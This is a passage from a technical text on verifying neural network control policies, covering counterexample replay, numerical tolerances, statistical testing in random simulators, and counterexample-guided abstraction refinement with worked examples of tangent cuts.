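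A complete test would determine whether any start state leads along the path with the policy choosing the path's action at every step. Vinzent and colleagues point out that the formula for this test needs n copies of the network for a path of n steps. In one of their benchmarks, a sliding-tile puzzle, the network has 32 hidden neurons and the shortest violation takes four steps. Checking one candidate takes four evaluations of the network, each lasting a tiny fraction of a second, while the complete test would require a solver query with 128 ReLUs.

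The researchers chose the test that takes less computation. If it wrongly rejects a path, the verifier refines the abstraction and can still find the real violation. They prove that the procedure reaches the right answer in finitely many rounds, because each rejection removes at least one candidate. The drawback is that it needs extra rounds. On a benchmark in which a truck delivers packages over a bridge with limited capacity, one policy needed 22 rounds, and 20 of them ended with a policy-spurious candidate. The paper suggests that most of these rounds went into finding the right start state.

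The violation in that case was only one step long, so a complete test would have needed a single copy of the network and would probably have saved many of the 20 rounds. The complete test looks like the better choice for very short paths, and the faster, incomplete test for longer paths or larger networks. Vinzent and colleagues didn't implement the complete test, so there is no direct measurement of the trade-off. Their closest comparison is with bounded model checking in nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, which also needs one copy of the network per step. It took 1,500 seconds on the truck benchmark, against 64 for their method. But nuXmv had to search for the path as well as check it, and its methods aren't designed for neural networks.

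### Rounding errors and tolerances

Verifiers usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a counterexample can fail a replay by a tiny margin even if the environment model is perfect.

Marabou checks candidate counterexamples before it reports them. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) explains that a linear-programming solver looks for an assignment that satisfies the linear constraints, and Marabou then checks this assignment against the activation functions. If they hold, Marabou returns SAT with the counterexample. If not, it splits the query into cases. This check uses the solver's own arithmetic, so an outside check is still worthwhile. Marabou's separate proof checker doesn't provide one, because it only handles UNSAT answers.

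The most detailed rules for checking a counterexample outside the tool that found it come from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between neural network verifiers. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so the organisers need a precise definition of "valid". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports cases where the same counterexample produced different outputs on different hardware. The organisers published two sets of scores that year, one with no tolerance and one that allowed a violation to fall short by up to 10⁻⁶.

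The VNN-COMP rules changed again in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tolerance on the constraints changes the problem. For example, a network that returns its input unchanged, with inputs from 0 to 1, is safe if only outputs of 1.00005 or more are unsafe. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, however, 1.00005 becomes an acceptable counterexample, so a proof of safety and a counterexample would both count as correct.

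The new rules treat inputs and outputs differently:

- The input must satisfy the original constraints exactly.
- The organisers ignore the output that the tool reports. They compute it again in a fixed environment, with specified versions of the software, and test it against the original constraints.
- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct.
- If the output misses by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

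Ladner and colleagues call it a compromise to use the same software for every reference run. The reference run rounds its numbers too, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid in one software environment and invalid in another. Using the same software makes the verdict repeatable, but the verdict still depends on which software is used.

These rules cover a single evaluation of a network, but much of their logic also applies to trajectories. The start state should satisfy the start condition exactly, and the simulated run should violate the property exactly. A tolerance should be used only when comparing states to decide whether two runs count as the same.

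A fixed tolerance works poorly for long runs because rounding errors accumulate in the same way as model errors. If each step adds an error of 10⁻⁶ and the system stretches distances by a factor of 1.5 per step, the gap can exceed 10⁻⁴ by the tenth step and reach 0.0066 by the twentieth. A replay that allows 10⁻⁴ throughout may then label a real trajectory spurious. The tolerance can instead grow with the number of steps, or the simulator can be restarted from each reported state to compare one step at a time.

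Policies that choose from a list of actions are more fragile because they usually pick the action with the highest score, and a rounding error can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. Near-ties are common in solver output because linear programming tends to return points on the edge of the permitted region. A query also normally accepts a tie for either action, while the running code always breaks it the same way. A simple remedy is to ask the solver for a witness in which the chosen action wins by some margin, such as 0.001. An UNSAT answer to this stricter query doesn't prove the property, because violations with a smaller margin may exist.

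Rounding is less of a problem when states are whole numbers. In the benchmarks of Vinzent and colleagues, every state variable is a bounded integer, so replayed states can be compared exactly and rounding can affect only the network's scores.

### Hidden states and simulators that cannot be set

Step 3 assumes that the witness contains everything the simulator needs, but it often contains only what the policy observes. Aurora's 30 inputs record recent delays and losses. A network simulator also needs the link's capacity, its queue length and the behaviour of other senders, and many combinations of these could produce the same 30 numbers. A failed replay from one combination doesn't show that the counterexample is spurious, because another combination might reproduce it.

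The replay therefore has to search for a hidden state that fits the witness, by looking for a simulated run whose last ten observations equal those in the witness and continuing it from there. If the search finds such a run and it goes on to violate the property, the counterexample is real. If the search finds none, it may have been too short, or the history may be impossible, like the one that combines rising delays with gradients that indicate falling delays. Only an argument that covers all hidden states can show that the history is impossible.

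A Pensieve witness is easier to replay because the simulator needs little beyond the download speed of each chunk, which the witness contains. The simulator computes the playback buffer from these speeds, whereas whiRL's transition relation leaves it unconstrained, so the replay diverges from the witness at the first step where the witness has an impossible buffer value. The policy may still choose the lowest resolution in the simulated run, in which case the violation is real even though the reported trajectory is impossible.

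Some simulators can't be set to a chosen state. They start from one or a few reset states and change state only through actions. For bounded model checking, the cleanest solution is to use exactly these reset states as the start condition, so that every counterexample begins where the simulator can. This doesn't help with k-induction, whose counterexamples begin in arbitrary states. Replaying one would mean searching for a sequence of actions that leads from a reset state to the reported starting state. Physical plants are the extreme case. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) studies a real water-treatment system through logs of 25 sensors and 26 variables of its control software, and nobody can set such a plant to an arbitrary combination of those 51 values.

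### Random simulators

In a stochastic simulator, two runs from the same state with the same actions may differ, so one failed replay is weak evidence that a counterexample is spurious. If the property must never be violated, a single matching run proves the counterexample real, but no number of failed replays proves it spurious. After 300 runs without a match, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a match is below 1%, but a violation with a probability of one in a million would still be real.

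Failed runs are stronger evidence when the property itself is about probability, for example that the system should reach a bad state with probability at most r. For such properties, Wang and colleagues learn a probabilistic model from logs of the system, group states with predicates, and check the property in the model. The counterexample is a set of abstract paths that end in a bad state and whose probabilities in the model add up to more than r. It is spurious if the matching runs of the real system have a total probability of at most r. Nobody can calculate this total without an exact model, so they estimate it by running the system. A run matches if it follows one of the paths in the set after its states are grouped in the same way. They don't compare exact values because a random system with continuous variables practically never repeats a trajectory.

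To decide when to stop, they use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates its evidence after every run. One picks a margin δ and sets p₀ = r − δ and p₁ = r + δ. After n runs, d of which match, the evidence is the ratio

R = p₁ᵈ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᵈ / (p₀ᵈ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵈ).

R compares how likely the observed matches are if the true probability is p₁ with how likely they are if it is p₀. A large R supports a real counterexample, a small R supports a spurious one, and the test continues if R falls in between.

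Their running example is a protocol that passes messages between users to hide the sender, with a limit of r = 0.2. If we set δ = 0.05 and accept a 5% chance of error in each direction, the test stops when R reaches 19 or falls to 1/19. Each match multiplies R by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67, and each run without a match multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. If no run matches, the test classifies the counterexample as spurious after 24 runs. If every run matches, it classifies it as real after 6. If one run in ten matches, the test takes about 50 runs on average. Halving δ to 0.025 raises the 24 runs to 48. If the true probability lies between r − δ and r + δ, the 5% error bounds no longer apply and the test may give either answer.

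The 5% is the rate at which the test accepts clearly spurious counterexamples, although Wang and colleagues state it as a bound on the probability that the system satisfies the property even though the method has reported a counterexample. The chance of error grows over a refinement loop, which runs a new test in each round and stops at the first counterexample it accepts. If twenty rounds each test a spurious counterexample with an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A long loop therefore needs a much stricter limit for each test, which requires more simulator runs.

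A "spurious" result also doesn't prove that the system is safe, because the system may exceed the limit through paths outside the set. The method then adds the sampled runs to the model's data and refines the model, as "Counterexamples and refinement for probabilistic safety bounds" explains.

### Replay in recent tools

Among the tools from 2025 and 2026 that use replay, FlexiFal, which Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) present in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, comes closest to the seven steps. It trains a neural network to imitate a whole physical system, such as an aircraft's ground collision avoidance system, and searches for an input that takes the imitation into an unsafe state. The input consists of a start state, a control signal and a time, which is enough to run a simulation. The tool runs each candidate in the simulators XSpeed or MATLAB. If the real model stays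 safe, the tool marks the candidate as spurious, removes it from the set of permitted inputs and searches again until it finds a real violation or runs out of time.

The network in FlexiFal models the environment, not a policy. It isn't guaranteed to cover all the system's behaviour, so FlexiFal can find violations but can't prove that there are none. Its way of excluding spurious candidates is also weak, because it removes only single points from a continuous set, and the next search may return a point almost identical to one already removed.

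Kundu and colleagues remove nondeterminism from their simulations. When the system may switch modes at any time within some period, the simulator switches at the first opportunity, so every replay is repeatable. But the replay misses violations that depend on a later switch, even though the original system could produce them. A counterexample judged spurious this way is therefore known to be spurious only for the simplified system.

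When *VESPA*, the verifier for decision-tree policies, can't prove safety, it returns a set of states that leaves the safe region, not a trajectory. The violating part of this set is of little use for correcting the policy, since by then it is too late to react. VESPA therefore goes back through the actions it recorded on the way to the set, from latest to earliest, and applies the inverse transition for each one to find the region where the system was some steps before. How far back it goes depends on the property, since a failure to reach a goal shows up only at the end of the run and may have been caused much earlier.

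Replaying a region means simulating a sample of states from it, and the sample can miss failures. In the experiment on whole runs, the 39 unproved regions without a simulated failure therefore remain undecided.

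## The refinement loop and what keeps it sound

A spurious counterexample doesn't settle whether the policy is safe, so the usual next step is to tighten the environment model to exclude the false trajectory and run the verifier again. Researchers call this cycle counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR).

### The loop and its three exits

The loop needs a policy, a property, a verifier and a way to check counterexamples, such as a concrete simulator. It produces a series of environment models M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on:

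1. Choose a first model M₀ that allows every real transition.
2. Verify the policy in the current model Mᵢ. If there is no violation, stop and report "safe".
3. Otherwise, check the counterexample. If it is real, stop and report the violation.
4. If it is spurious, build a model Mᵢ₊₁ that excludes it and still allows every real transition.
5. If time or memory has run out, stop and report "unknown". Otherwise, return to step 2.

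Descriptions of CEGAR often mention only the two conclusive exits. For example, *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) describes a loop that runs until an abstraction proves the system correct or a valid counterexample is found. For neural policies, the third, inconclusive exit matters in practice because a single query with several copies of the network can take hours.

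### From hardware designs to failure states

Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg, Somesh Jha, Yuan Lu and Helmut Veith presented the method in 2000 in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. Their longer 2003 paper, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, applies it to hardware designs with too many states to examine directly.

The method builds on two older ideas, localization reduction and predicate abstraction. Kurshan's localization reduction, from 1994, keeps only the variables closest to the property and lets the rest take any value. When a counterexample turns out to be spurious, it restores the exact behavior of some of the freed variables. Each variable is either exact or completely free, and the free ones are much like the input fields that whiRL 2.0 leaves unconstrained. Predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saïdi introduced in 1997, turns a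 system with infinitely many states into a finite one by recording only which of a chosen set of predicates are true.

Clarke and colleagues take their first predicates from the conditions in the program and from the property. If x and y each range from 0 to 2 and the program tests x = y, x < y and y = 2, the nine combinations fall into five abstract states. Clarke and colleagues then split abstract states where counterexamples show the grouping is too coarse.

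Their example of a split has twelve states in four groups of three, and the verifier reports a path through the groups in order. Checking which states the system can really reach along this path gives 4, 5 and 6 in the second group, only 9 in the third, and none in the fourth. The third group, which contains 7, 8 and 9, is the failure state because 9 has no transition to the fourth group. The model allows the false path only because it treats 9 as the same state as 7, which has such a transition but is unreachable. The refinement must therefore separate 7 from 9.

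State 8 can go with either. Clarke and colleagues prove that states like this make it NP-hard in general to find the split with the fewest new abstract states. Without such states, a polynomial-time algorithm finds that split. Their tool therefore puts all states like 8 on the same side as 7, so its model may be larger than necessary.

On three industrial designs, the tool cut total checking time from 99 seconds to 9, from 486 to 33 and from 617 to 15. Two versions of an existing model checker had failed on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 350 variables. The new tool abstracted 144 of the variables and found a subtle error in the design after three refinement steps.

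### Why a poor refinement cannot break a proof

One condition keeps the loop sound. For every round i and all x, u and x′,

E(x, u, x′) implies Mᵢ(x, u, x′).

M₀ over-approximates the real environment by step 1, and step 4 preserves this property. If the loop reaches a model with no violation, that model is therefore also an over-approximation, and its proof of safety holds for the real system. This argument doesn't depend on how the refinements were chosen. A tool could pick them at random or ask a language model for suggestions, and a poor choice would only waste time.

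A refinement often adds a constraint C to the current model. The only check needed is that every real transition satisfies C. This check also protects the proof from errors in the replay. If a faulty simulator labels a real violation as spurious, no valid constraint can exclude it, so the loop gets stuck and never reports "safe".

The loop cannot repair an initial model that omits a real transition, because refinement only removes behaviour. Replay can expose extra transitions through spurious counterexamples, but it cannot reveal a missing one, because the verifier returns only trajectories that the model allows. The verifier may therefore produce a proof that does not account for the missing transition.

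The condition is slightly stronger than necessary. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the original query is UNSAT whenever the refined one is. A refinement may then remove real behaviour, as long as at least one violation remains if the original query has any. For example, excluding a start state is sound if we have proved that no violation begins there.

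The tool CEGARETTE uses this freedom for networks simplified by merging neurons. In one example, the original network computes 34x for positive inputs and the merged one computes 70x. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 800 for x between 20 and 21. The original network's output is at most 714 in that range, but the merged network gives 1,400 at x = 20, which is a spurious violation. Splitting the merged neurons would restore the original network, so the process would take longer than verifying the original directly.

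CEGARETTE instead raises the limit on the merged network's output from 800 to 1,486. Over these inputs, the merged network outputs at least 1,400 and the original at most 714, so the merged network's output is always at least 686 higher. If the merged network stays at or below 1,486, the original therefore stays at or below 800. The merged network's highest output is 1,470, so the new query is UNSAT and the proof is valid. In this toy case, the bound of 714 already answers the original question. The method can save time only where bounding the difference takes less work than answering the original question directly. On benchmarks for aircraft collision avoidance and digit recognition, Cohen and colleagues report that it solved significantly more queries within the time limit and needed far fewer refinement steps.

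### A refinement that leads to a false proof

The example with one curved term shows what happens when a refinement removes real violations. If the property now requires x to be below 0.255 after one step, the real system violates it, because the next state is at least 0.255 for every start between about 0.529 and 0.671.

The solver returns x₀ = 0.5 with y₀ = 0, so the reported next state is 0.5. Replay gives 0.25, so the counterexample is spurious. Suppose someone concludes that starts near 0.5 are harmless and discards all starts from 0.3 to 0.7. This removes every real violation.

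The loop continues as normal, and the model still allows false violations for starts between 0.255 and 0.3, and between 0.7 and about 0.806. In the next two rounds, the solver returns one start from each range. Replay correctly labels both as spurious, and the same rule discards the starts around them. The fourth query is UNSAT, so the loop reports that the system is safe. The solver and the simulator gave correct answers in every round, and the only mistake was the rule for discarding starts.

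The replay from 0.5 justifies discarding only 0.5. Excluding nearby starts as well requires an argument about the real system. Between 0 and 1, moving the start moves the next state by at most the same distance. The replayed state, 0.25, is 0.005 below the limit, so all starts less than 0.005 away from 0.5 are safe. The radius of 0.2 is forty times the radius this argument supports.

It is better to add a constraint that every real transition satisfies, such as y ≥ x − 0.25, which comes from the tangent to the curve at 0.5. It is valid because x² − (x − 0.25) = (x − 0.5)², which is never negative. At x = 0.5 it forces y to be at least 0.25, which rules out the counterexample. The model then allows violations only for starts between 0.525 and about 0.806, a range that includes every start that leads to a real violation.

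Fitting bounds to simulated samples fails in the same way. Suppose someone runs the simulator from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and gets next states of 0, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.2375 and 0.1. The constraint "the next state is at most 0.25" holds for all five runs and excludes the spurious counterexample, but it also excludes every real violation. The next query is UNSAT, and the proof is false. Raising the bound to 0.254 to allow for sampling error would give the same result.

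Samples are still useful for suggesting a bound, as long as someone proves it for every state before adding it to the model. Here the proof would fail at x = 0.6, where the next state is 0.26. Without equations for the environment, there may be nothing to prove the bound from. "Ruling out counterexamples when the true environment is not known exactly" discusses this problem.

### Progress

A refinement loop can be sound without making progress. If it changes nothing after each spurious counterexample, it is still sound, but it may keep receiving the same one forever. A loop makes progress if a counterexample never returns once it has been excluded.

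Tsukada, Unno and colleagues (2025), in *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)*, explain progress by treating CEGAR as two searches that respond to each other. They define a score L(τ, A) for a trajectory τ and a set of predicates A, which is −1 if τ is a violation in the model built from A and 1 otherwise. The verifier looks for a trajectory that scores −1 against the current predicates, and refinement looks for predicates that score 1 against the current trajectory. The name "primal-dual" comes from linear programming, where a minimisation problem and a matching maximisation problem bound each other in a similar way.

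A set of predicates that scores 1 against every trajectory proves safety. If a trajectory scores −1 against every available set, the loop returns "unknown". Either the violation is real or the predicates are too weak to exclude it, and replay can help decide which.

Adding predicates can change a trajectory's score from −1 to 1 but never back, so excluded trajectories stay excluded if each round keeps the old predicates and adds new ones. If each round replaces the old predicates, the loop may cycle: the new predicates exclude the second counterexample but readmit the first, and refinement then produces the original predicates again. The same holds for constraints on an environment. Dropping old constraints to keep the queries small is sound, because each earlier model also contained every real transition, but progress is no longer guaranteed.

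A refinement loop can be guaranteed to make progress and still never end. FlexiFal removes only single points, so it could run forever without testing the same candidate twice.

### Termination

If the system has finitely many states and every refinement makes progress, the loop must end. In the method of Clarke and colleagues, each refinement splits at least one abstract state, and every part contains at least one concrete state. Twelve concrete states in four groups can therefore be split at most eight times, after which the model is the system itself. A similar argument covers neural policies over bounded integers, as "Splitting abstract states with new predicates" explains. This limit is mostly theoretical, since a system with ten variables of 100 values each has 10²⁰ states.

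A finite state space also makes it easier to check counterexamples to liveness properties. These counterexamples are cycles of abstract states, and a real run that follows such a cycle may need several rounds to return to the same concrete state. If the smallest abstract state on the cycle contains m concrete states, a run that goes round m + 1 times must visit one of them twice, so it contains a real cycle. Clarke and colleagues prove that checking m + 1 rounds is always enough to determine whether the abstract cycle is spurious. No such limit exists when the abstract states on the cycle each contain infinitely many concrete states.

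The refinement loop may never terminate if the state space is infinite. Tsukada and colleagues use a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step, with −3 as the bad state. The counter is safe, but in this example every available predicate has the form x = c. With the predicates x = 0 and x = −3, all other numbers form a single abstract state. That state contains both 1, which follows 0, and −4, which leads to −3, so the model has a path from 0 to −3. Adding x = 1, then x = 2, and so on makes the path one step longer each time. These predicates can exclude each individual path, but no finite set of them proves safety.

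The predicate x ≥ 0 would be enough to prove safety, but even if it were available, the refinement step could keep choosing equalities instead. To prevent this, Jhala and McMillan (2006) sort the predicates into finite layers and always take new ones from the lowest layer that excludes the current counterexample. Let layer n contain x = n, x = −n, x ≥ n and x ≥ −n. Layer 0 then contains only x = 0 and x ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0 excludes every false path, the loop never needs a higher layer and ends after at most two refinements. Tsukada and colleagues prove that this approach always terminates if some finite set of the available predicates proves safety.

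With continuous states, whether refinement finishes depends largely on the margin between the real system and the limit. In the original two-step example, the highest real value of x₂ is 0.1924 and the limit is 0.22, so the margin is 0.0276. The stretching factor L is 1, so by the earlier bound, an error of at most ε per step adds up to at most 2ε over the two steps. Once ε is below 0.0138 for every state, no spurious violation is possible. Any refinement that keeps reducing the error everywhere must therefore finish.

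Without a margin, the loop may never end. Suppose the unsafe condition is x₁ > 0.26. The real system is safe because its largest x₁ is exactly 0.26, reached from x₀ = 0.6. A tool that adds tangents by repeated halving, at 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on, never adds one at exactly 0.6, so after any number of rounds the model still allows y slightly below 0.36 there and x₁ slightly above 0.26. A tangent at 0.6, together with the one at 0.5, would end the loop immediately.

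### Falling back on the exact query

A verifier can avoid a long loop by switching to the exact query after the first spurious counterexample, as whiRL 2.0 does. This works only if the solver can handle the exact query. A solver that accepts only piecewise-linear constraints could not handle the example with x².

If the coarse query takes time a, the exact one takes time f, and a share p of the coarse queries end in a spurious counterexample, the average time is a + p·f. This is less than f when a < (1 − p)·f. A coarse query that takes a tenth as long as the exact one therefore saves time on average if it settles more than one case in ten.

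Gradual refinement can be faster if a slightly better model is enough for a proof, but each extra round adds a query. Cohen and colleagues note that, for networks with merged neurons, these rounds can in extreme cases take longer than verifying the original network. A sensible compromise would be to refine for a few rounds and then solve the exact query.

### Retraining the policy inside the loop

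Trainify, a framework from 2022, changes the policy as well as the model. It divides the state space into boxes, which serve as the abstract states, and trains the policy on boxes instead of individual states. For each state variable, the network takes the lower and upper ends of the box as inputs. It therefore chooses the same action everywhere in a box, which rules out policy-spurious paths.

After training, Trainify builds a graph of the boxes. For each box, it runs the network once to get the action, uses the equations of motion to calculate a range that contains every possible next state, and adds an edge to every box that overlaps this range. For example, in a task where an underpowered car must drive up a hill, an action of 0.001 from the box with position 0 to 0.2 and velocity 0 to 0.02 leads to positions from 0 to 0.22 and velocities from −0.0035 to 0.0165. A model checker then looks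 for violations in the graph.

If Trainify finds a violation, it splits the box where the violation occurs and resumes training on the finer boxes. It halves the box only along the variables that appear in the property. For the property that the car eventually reaches the hilltop, it would split the position range into 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2 and leave the velocity range unchanged. Halving the box along all n variables would create 2ⁿ new boxes.

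Trainify doesn't check whether a counterexample is real. Its developers explain that the start state behind a violation lies somewhere inside a box and is hard to identify. They accept some unnecessary refinements and argue that finer boxes also improve the policy's performance. As a result, the loop doesn't stop when a violation is real, and since the policy changes in each round, a violation that has disappeared may come back. The final proof can still be sound, because it covers the final policy and the final boxes.

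Soundness requires the graph to have an edge for every real transition, and Trainify could miss some in two ways. First, it calculates the ends of each range of next states with SciPy, a general numerical library. If the optimiser stopped at a local extreme, the range would be too small and the graph would lack real transitions. Second, the published overlap test checks only whether either end of a box lies inside the range, so it misses a box that contains the entire range. For instance, if the next velocities run from 0.002 to 0.016, the test misses the box from 0 to 0.02. This may be only an error in the description, since the tool stores its boxes in an index that supports a proper search for intersections.

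The developers tested Trainify on six control tasks, with 16 combinations of network and property. It verified all 16, and simulation found no violations. For comparison, they trained policies conventionally and checked them with Verisig 2.0, which over-approximates a system's reachable states. Verisig verified 8 of the 16, gave no answer for 2 and didn't support the property in the other 6. Simulation found violations in 3 of the 8 unverified cases, so the remaining 5 show the limits of the verifier and are little evidence about the policies.

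In the eight cases that both tools verified, the times in seconds were:

| Task and property | Hidden layers | Trainify, per iteration | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 16 | 26.8 | 45.5 |
| Mountain car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 200 | 29.1 | 3,709 |
| B1 reaches its target | 2 × 20 | 89.0 | 4.6 |
| B1 reaches its target | 2 × 100 | 66 | 28.2 |
| B1 stays in the safe region | 2 × 20 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
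| B1 stays in the safe region | 2 × 100 | 3.8 | 28.2 |
| Tora stays in the safe region | 3 × 100 | 1,132 | 1,271 |
| Tora stays in the safe region | 3 × 200 | 1,242 | 6,829 |

B1 is a small nonlinear system, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm. Larger networks barely slow Trainify, because it only evaluates the network and never encodes it as constraints. Its reported times are averages per iteration, so a task that needs ten iterations takes ten times the reported time.

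Training on boxes had little effect on performance. Average reward was higher than with conventional training in four of ten comparisons, equal in four and lower in two. The policies also lost reward more slowly when the developers added moderate noise to the states, probably because a slightly disturbed state often stays in the same box.

The method needs known, deterministic equations of motion and a small number of state variables. Halving the range of each of Aurora's 30 inputs once would give 2³⁰ boxes, more than a billion. The method also can't determine whether an existing controller is safe, because it verifies only a policy it has trained itself. To verify an existing controller, the policy must stay fixed and only the environment model can change.

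*Reinfier and Reintrainer* criticises verification-in-the-loop training, the family to which Trainify belongs, as inefficient, hard to deploy and weak in both reward and property satisfaction. The paper presents a competing framework and reports that it outperformed the state of the art on six public benchmarks. Trainify's figures partly support the complaint about efficiency. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, each iteration took 3,266 seconds for verification and 135 seconds for training.

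## Tightening the constraints that encode the environment

When the environment model is a set of solver constraints, refinement means adding constraints or replacing loose ones with tighter ones, while the policy stays the same. The simplest refinement is a cut, a linear inequality that every real transition satisfies and the spurious counterexample violates. Three cuts are enough to prove the property in the example with one curved term.

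### The example in three rounds

The model's transition is x′ = x − y + 0.2u with u = ReLU(x − 0.5), where y replaces x². The initial constraints on y are y ≥ 0, y ≥ 2x − 1 and y ≤ x. A violation is a run with x₂ ≥ 0.22.

| Round | New constraints | States the solver returns | States in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.1875 |
| 2 | y ≥ x − 0.25 | 0.75, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.2375, 0.181 |
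| 3 | y ≥ 1.5x − 0.5625 and y ≥ 0.6x − 0.09 | none (UNSAT) | |

Each new constraint is the tangent to x² at a state from the previous counterexample. The tangent at a point t is 2tx − t², and

x² − (2tx − t²) = (x − t)²,

which is never negative. The inequality y ≥ 2tx − t² therefore holds for every real transition, whatever t is, and it can go into both steps of the query. At x = t it forces y to be at least the true square, so the solver can't return the same value of y again.

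The tangent at 0.5 rules out the first counterexample. The solver then returns a run from 0.75, where the constraints still allow y = 0.5 although the true square is 0.5625. The next state is 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.30. There the constraints allow y = 0.05 instead of 0.09, which gives x₂ = 0.25. Replaying the run with the true squares ends at 0.181, so this counterexample is also spurious, and the tangents at 0.75 and 0.30 exclude it.

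In round 3 the tangents touch the curve at 0, 0.30, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Neighbouring tangents cross halfway between their touching points, where the bound is loosest. The highest next state must occur at one of these crossings or at 0.5, where the policy switches on:

| x | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest next state in the model | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.20 |

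So x₁ is at most 0.275. For x between 0.15 and 0.40, the next state is at most 0.4x + 0.09, so x₂ is at most 0.20. This is below 0.22, so the query is UNSAT. The real maximum of x₂ is 0.1924, so the final model is still slightly loose, but it is tight enough to prove this property.

Two of the three tangents would have been enough, provided one of them was the tangent at 0.30. The tangents at 0.5 and 0.30 limit x₁ to at most 0.30 and x₂ to at most 0.21. The tangents at 0.75 and 0.30 give bounds of 0.305 and 0.212. The tangents at 0.5 and 0.75 would not have been enough, because they still allow x₂ = 0.25.

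The second counterexample was also avoidable. After round 1, a solver can use a single copy of the policy to compute the highest possible x₁, which is 0.30. The second step therefore only needs bounds for states between 0 and 0.30, and the tangent at the upper end of that range is the one at 0.30. Recomputing the ranges after each cut would have finished the proof one round earlier.

### What cuts cost

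A tangent adds one inequality per step and no new variables or cases. It can also remove cases. Once x₁ is at most 0.30, the second copy of the policy always outputs 0, so its ReLU needs only one case and the query needs two linear programs instead of four.

One could also add tangents at regular intervals before the first query. If the touching points are a distance d apart, the largest error is (d/2)². The earlier margin argument requires an error below 0.0138, which regular spacing achieves with four extra tangents, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, whereas the counterexamples led to three. The difference is small with one variable, but the size of a regular grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, while counterexamples identify the regions that matter for the property.

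*Invariant Checking of NRA Transition Systems via Incremental Reduction to LRA* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018) automated a loop of this kind for systems that multiply variables. These systems contain no neural policies. The first model replaces each product with a function constrained only by simple facts, such as the sign of the result. After a spurious counterexample, the tool adds every tangent and monotonicity constraint that the counterexample violates. It adds constraints found at one step to the transition relation, so they apply at all steps.

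Adding all the new constraints at once leaves many redundant ones, which slow down later rounds. The tool uses the solver to find an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that is contradictory on its own, and keeps only the new constraints in that subset. In the example, this could discard the tangent at 0.5 or the one at 0.75. Tangent points with many digits also slow down solvers that use exact fractions, so the tool moves such points to nearby whole numbers. A tangent moved to t is still valid, but for x² it excludes the value reported at x only if that value is too low by more than (x − t)².

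On 114 benchmarks with an hour each, the tool produced 60 proofs and found 15 violations. A version with the simple facts but no refinement produced 37 proofs and found no violations, so most of the gain probably comes from the refinement loop. Bounded model checking with Z3, a general solver that handled the products exactly, found more violations than the tool did, with 26.

The tool has trouble confirming violations because the solver must return exactly the right value for every product, which almost never happens by chance. Cimatti and colleagues partly solve this by fixing one factor of each product at the value the solver reported. This makes the product linear, and the solver then searches again for a real run. For a policy with a concrete simulator, replaying the counterexample serves the same purpose.

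The best order in which to add constraints remains open. *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2026) compares two designs for integer problems. The older, by Cimatti and colleagues, tries three groups of constraints in turn and stops at the first group that yields anything. The newer adds all violated constraints in one pass and tries to repair the solver's answer before the next round. It also adds bounds based on secants. For integers x and n, the secant through x² at n and n + 1 is a lower bound on x² because (x − n)(x − n − 1) is never negative, and the bound is exact at x = n and x = n + 1.

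### When no cut will help

A tangent bounds x² only from below, so it doesn't help when the upper bound is too loose. Suppose a different property requires the next state to be at least 0.19 whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6. The real system satisfies it, since the lowest next state is 0.24. But at x = 0.5 the model's upper bound y ≤ x allows y = 0.5, which gives a next state of 0. No cut can tighten this bound over the whole range, because a linear upper bound on x² must be at least 0 at x = 0 and at least 1 at x = 1, and therefore can't go below y = x in between.

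This limit applies to cuts in general. Linear inequalities can shrink the permitted region no further than the convex hull of the curve, which is the smallest region without dents that contains it. Making the model tighter than that requires splitting it into cases.

Products need cases even for tangents. The tangent plane to the product xy at a point (a, b) is bx + ay − ab, and the difference is

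xy − (bx + ay − ab) = (x − a)(y − b).

The tangent plane lies below the product xy if x and y are both above or both below their values at the touching point, and above it otherwise. The solver therefore has to split on these conditions for each cut. Cimatti and colleagues also found that the loop can run forever, improving the upper bound in a region where the lower bound needs tightening. They prevent this by adding further tangents, so that a growing box around the touching points always has both bounds.

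Functions such as sine bend upwards in some places and downwards in others. The method in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018) chooses between a tangent and a secant by checking how the curve bends at the reported point and whether the reported value is too high or too low. A tangent to such a curve is valid only until it crosses the curve, so the method also computes an interval on which the constraint holds.

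### Splitting a variable's range

Splitting [0, 1] at 0.5 gives two cases, each with its own secant. The upper bound is y ≤ 0.5x on the left and y ≤ 1.5x − 0.5 on the right. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, the next state is now at least 0.2, which proves the property with the limit of 0.19.

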